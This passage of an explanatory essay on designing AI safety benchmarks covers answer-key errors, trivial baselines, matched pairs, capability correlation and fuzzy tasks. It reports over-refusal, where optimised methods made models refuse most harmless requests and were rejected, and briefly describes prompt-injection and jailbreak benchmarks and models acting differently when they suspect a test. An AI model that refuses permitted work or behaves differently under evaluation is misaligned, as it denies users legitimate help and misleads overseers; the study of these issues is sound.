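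Their checklist also covers errors in the answer key. They discuss BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries, where a check of 500 sampled tasks found that 11.65% of the reference queries were wrong. A model that wrote only correct queries would score about 88%, or somewhat more if some of the wrong reference queries still returned the right result. Measuring headroom up to 100% would therefore overstate it.

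Few benchmark builders had followed the advice about reporting. Of the ten benchmarks in the audit, only GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, included a score for anything like a trivial agent, in this case a search engine. Only MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, included a measure of statistical significance.

Neither set of rules requires a partial-input baseline, matched pairs or a run with random rewards. The omission is understandable for Zhu and colleagues, who write about testing agents rather than training them. The August 2026 study instead made the agents improve scores on several benchmarks at once, then tested the result on a benchmark they had never seen.

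### Optimising one benchmark

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, the researchers gave one team of agents a single benchmark to improve on prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. It closed −11.9% of the gap on a second benchmark, meaning it made the model worse, and 2.0% on a third.

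A larger version of the experiment used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on three benchmarks the team had not optimised, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1.

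A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on HarmBench and StrongREJECT because it never helps with a harmful one, which leaves no room for a better method to score higher. The researchers therefore rejected methods that made a model refuse too many harmless requests. On HarmBench, the rejected methods closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the accepted ones. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. One method left the model complying with only 6% of harmless requests, when the minimum allowed was 58%.

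The same thing happened when agents tried to fix ten problems at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version got 48.0 points but refused too often, and the best acceptable version got 21.6. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections.

In the main experiment, each team had to improve results on three to five benchmarks. Its score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each one. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't get a high score by exploiting just one benchmark. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method also did better than the untrained model on a hidden benchmark.

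The hidden benchmark had to use different data but test the same cause of misbehaviour. A model that lies under pressure and a model that lies because the user told it to are both deceptive, but a fix for one may not work on the other. If the researchers had trained on the first and tested on the second, a failure would have been hard to interpret. The data should also come from a different collection process, because a new dataset can still contain the old shortcut, as happened with the harder programming problems in the April 2026 study of automated researchers.

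### Safety scores that track general capability

A model may get a higher safety score simply because it is more capable. In that case, using a larger model is like using a trivial heuristic, because it raises the score without any safety technique.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a way to check for this in *Safetywashing*. They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score per model, using the weighted sum that captured the most variation between models (about 71%). For each safety benchmark, they then measured how closely its ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability.

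The correlation with capability was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which people had used to measure alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so MT-Bench looked much like another capability test. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work, around half of the safety benchmarks had a high correlation. Ren and colleagues recommend that builders of safety benchmarks publish this correlation, because they found it hard to guess in advance. They add that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

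Later results vary by benchmark. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures agents' tendency toward unsafe behaviour, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular measure of general ability. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test based on human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

Results can depend on the choice of metric. Wang and colleagues found that a model's score on the college-subject test MMLU correlated at 0.71 with its balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but at only 0.16 with the share of safe records it recognised as safe. Small samples can also mislead. Two safety measures had a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models they compared, but 0.02 across 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

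A correlation across models may also have a cause other than capability. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) covers ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, general knowledge correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate and at 0.84 with a measure of cultural sensitivity. Removing each model's average and each language's average shrank the correlations to −0.03 and 0.23, so most of the original relationship came from differences between whole models or whole languages. Models differ in safety training as well as knowledge, and the raw correlation can't separate their effects.

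Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models on honesty, resistance to manipulation and other kinds of alignment, and found that a model good at one tended to be good at the rest. They interpret this as a general alignment factor, but general capability could produce the same pattern. Their rankings are mixed evidence for the capability explanation, since the largest of four Qwen3 models scored highest, but Mistral's large model scored below its small one.

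A model can also appear safe because it is too weak to complete a harmful task. AgentHarm scores safety as one minus the fraction of a harmful task that an agent completes. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest safety score, 0.89, of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, although it was among the weakest on graduate-level science questions. It may have refused the tasks or tried and failed, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

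This matters most for claims that compare different models. When researchers compare one model before and after training, they can measure its capability both times, and a gain in safety with no gain in capability is easier to credit to the training.

### An example: declining unanswerable questions

In an invented example, researchers want to claim that their training method teaches a model to decline a question when the accompanying passage doesn't contain the answer. They can choose between two tasks.

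Task A has 1,000 questions, of which 700 are unanswerable. The score is the percentage of correct decisions to answer or decline. A model that always declines scores 70%. A rule that declines whenever the question contains a word such as "why", "will" or "best" scores 86%, because the people who invented the unanswerable questions used those words a lot. The trained model scores 88%. Its adjusted score is

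(88 − 86) / (100 − 86) = 14%

so the model covers only 14% of the headroom. Even that may be luck. If the model and the rule make their mistakes independently, the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.5 points, and the model's lead is 2.

Balanced accuracy would help only with the constant answer, whose score would fall to 50%. If the keyword rule is right on 630 of the 700 unanswerable questions and 230 of the 300 answerable ones, it would still score 83%.

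Task B has 500 matched pairs, each with one question and two versions of a passage. For the question "When did the bridge open?", one version gives 1931 as the year the bridge opened, and the other gives it as the year the bridge's architect opened an office. The model must answer in the first case and decline in the second, and a pair counts only if the model gets both right.

The question is the same in both items of a pair, so the keyword rule makes the same decision on both and gets 0% of pairs right, as does any other fixed rule that ignores the changed fact. Tossing a coin would get 25%. The trained model gets 64%, with a standard error of about 2 points. It is therefore right on between 64% and 82% of individual items, depending on how its mistakes are distributed across pairs. That is lower than its 88% on Task A, but it is far better evidence for the claim.

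Rules that read the passage could still score well. If the editors had usually made a question unanswerable by deleting a sentence, a rule that looks for the question's main verb in the passage might get 50% of pairs right, and the model's adjusted score would be only 28%. That rule fails on the bridge example because "opened" and "1931" appear in both versions. The researchers should also train a classifier on the passages alone to check whether the edited ones have a recognisable style, and have the editors start from an unanswerable passage in half the pairs.

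Next, the researchers check what the model could do before training. Suppose it got only 20% of pairs right, mostly because it tried to answer everything. But when asked to quote the sentence containing the answer, or say that there was none, it was right on both passages in 90% of pairs. So the model could tell the passages apart but didn't decline when it should have. If training with random rewards raises its score from 20% to 27%, then 37 of the 44 points it gained from the real rewards depended on the information in them.

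Finally, the researchers try the model on questions about product manuals that another team collected. A score near 60% would support the claim well beyond the original passages, while a score near 25% would suggest that the model had learned how one group of editors works. Questions about next year's weather would be a poor choice because they are unanswerable for a different reason, which the claim doesn't cover.

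### Artificial tasks and tasks that nobody can grade

Matched pairs are artificial, and a model that handles them may still fail with real users, who ask vaguer questions and have longer documents. But using natural data doesn't prevent shortcuts, as the news articles showed.

Researchers can also measure how realistic a test seems. Petrova and Burden had people rate 100 of their 904 scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.91 for how natural the exchange felt and 3.86 for how likely it was to occur. They attributed the lower figure to scenarios they had deliberately made hostile. People's ratings don't establish whether a model would classify the scenarios as realistic, which matters if it behaves differently on inputs it classifies as likely tests. Researchers can use a small set of artificial pairs to test what the model learned, and a larger natural set to measure how much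 that helps in practice.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where it is harder to specify what a good result is. People judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture shows a bus. On others their judgment is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues call these hard to supervise. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much more capable one.

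Much of alignment research consists of such judgments, but most of the criteria above require known answers, so a researcher who follows them will tend to choose tasks that people can already grade. For example, the August 2026 study used ten kinds of misbehaviour, selected partly because public benchmarks for them existed. Success on such tasks may not carry over to tasks that people can't yet grade. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Researchers can't check whether this training worked if they can't grade the designs.

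Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of stand-in task with known answers. The first is a task that experts can grade but the experiment's supervisors cannot. The debate studies that hid a story from the judge resemble this, though their judges lacked information rather than expertise. The second is a research problem whose solution appeared after the model's training data ends. Older models are useful here because more results have appeared since their training.

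Stand-in tasks need the same checks as other tasks. If the task is to predict whether a published method worked, always answering yes may score well, because researchers are more likely to publish successes. Stand-ins also can't include mistakes that every expert would miss, because somebody has to be able to grade them. This limit doesn't justify choosing a task with an easy shortcut, since there is little reason to trust a method on questions with unknown answers if it can't beat a keyword rule on questions with known ones.

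Some shortcut-prone tasks are worth keeping, especially when a good replacement would take months to build. News summarisation could support a claim about understanding if researchers compared the model with lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences, on articles whose main point comes late. Customer-service tests could separately score the requests that call for action. However, each control only deals with a shortcut that somebody has already thought of.

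### Which criteria to give up first

A low partial-input score is the easiest criterion to give up. Removing every clue from the options of a law exam might also remove the wrong answers that test knowledge of the law. If matched pairs show that a model uses the whole input, leftover clues do less harm.

A researcher can next give up headroom on the test as a whole, as long as the simple rule fails on enough items to score those items separately, as with the CoinRun levels where the coin was moved.

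The run with random rewards may be too expensive for a large model. A smaller model is an imperfect substitute, because the effect of random rewards depends on what a model can already do. Researchers who skip the run can still claim that the score rose, but not that the model learned from the information in its rewards.

Researchers with only one dataset have to limit their claim to similar data. That may be enough for some uses. For example, a company that wants a model to decline questions about the company's manuals can test it on those manuals.

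Only some experiments need the other two checks. If the model fails, a separate test of its skill is essential to tell whether the method or the model was at fault. If the model succeeds, it evidently had the skill or acquired it, and the starting score matters more. Checking the judges is essential when human choices are the only training signal, but unnecessary when the answers are fixed.

Researchers should keep the written claim, which takes almost no effort to write, and the items on which the simple rule and the objective disagree. If a task can't supply such items, even in a small separate test, researchers should choose another task, because a larger dataset or a better model won't make up for the missing items.
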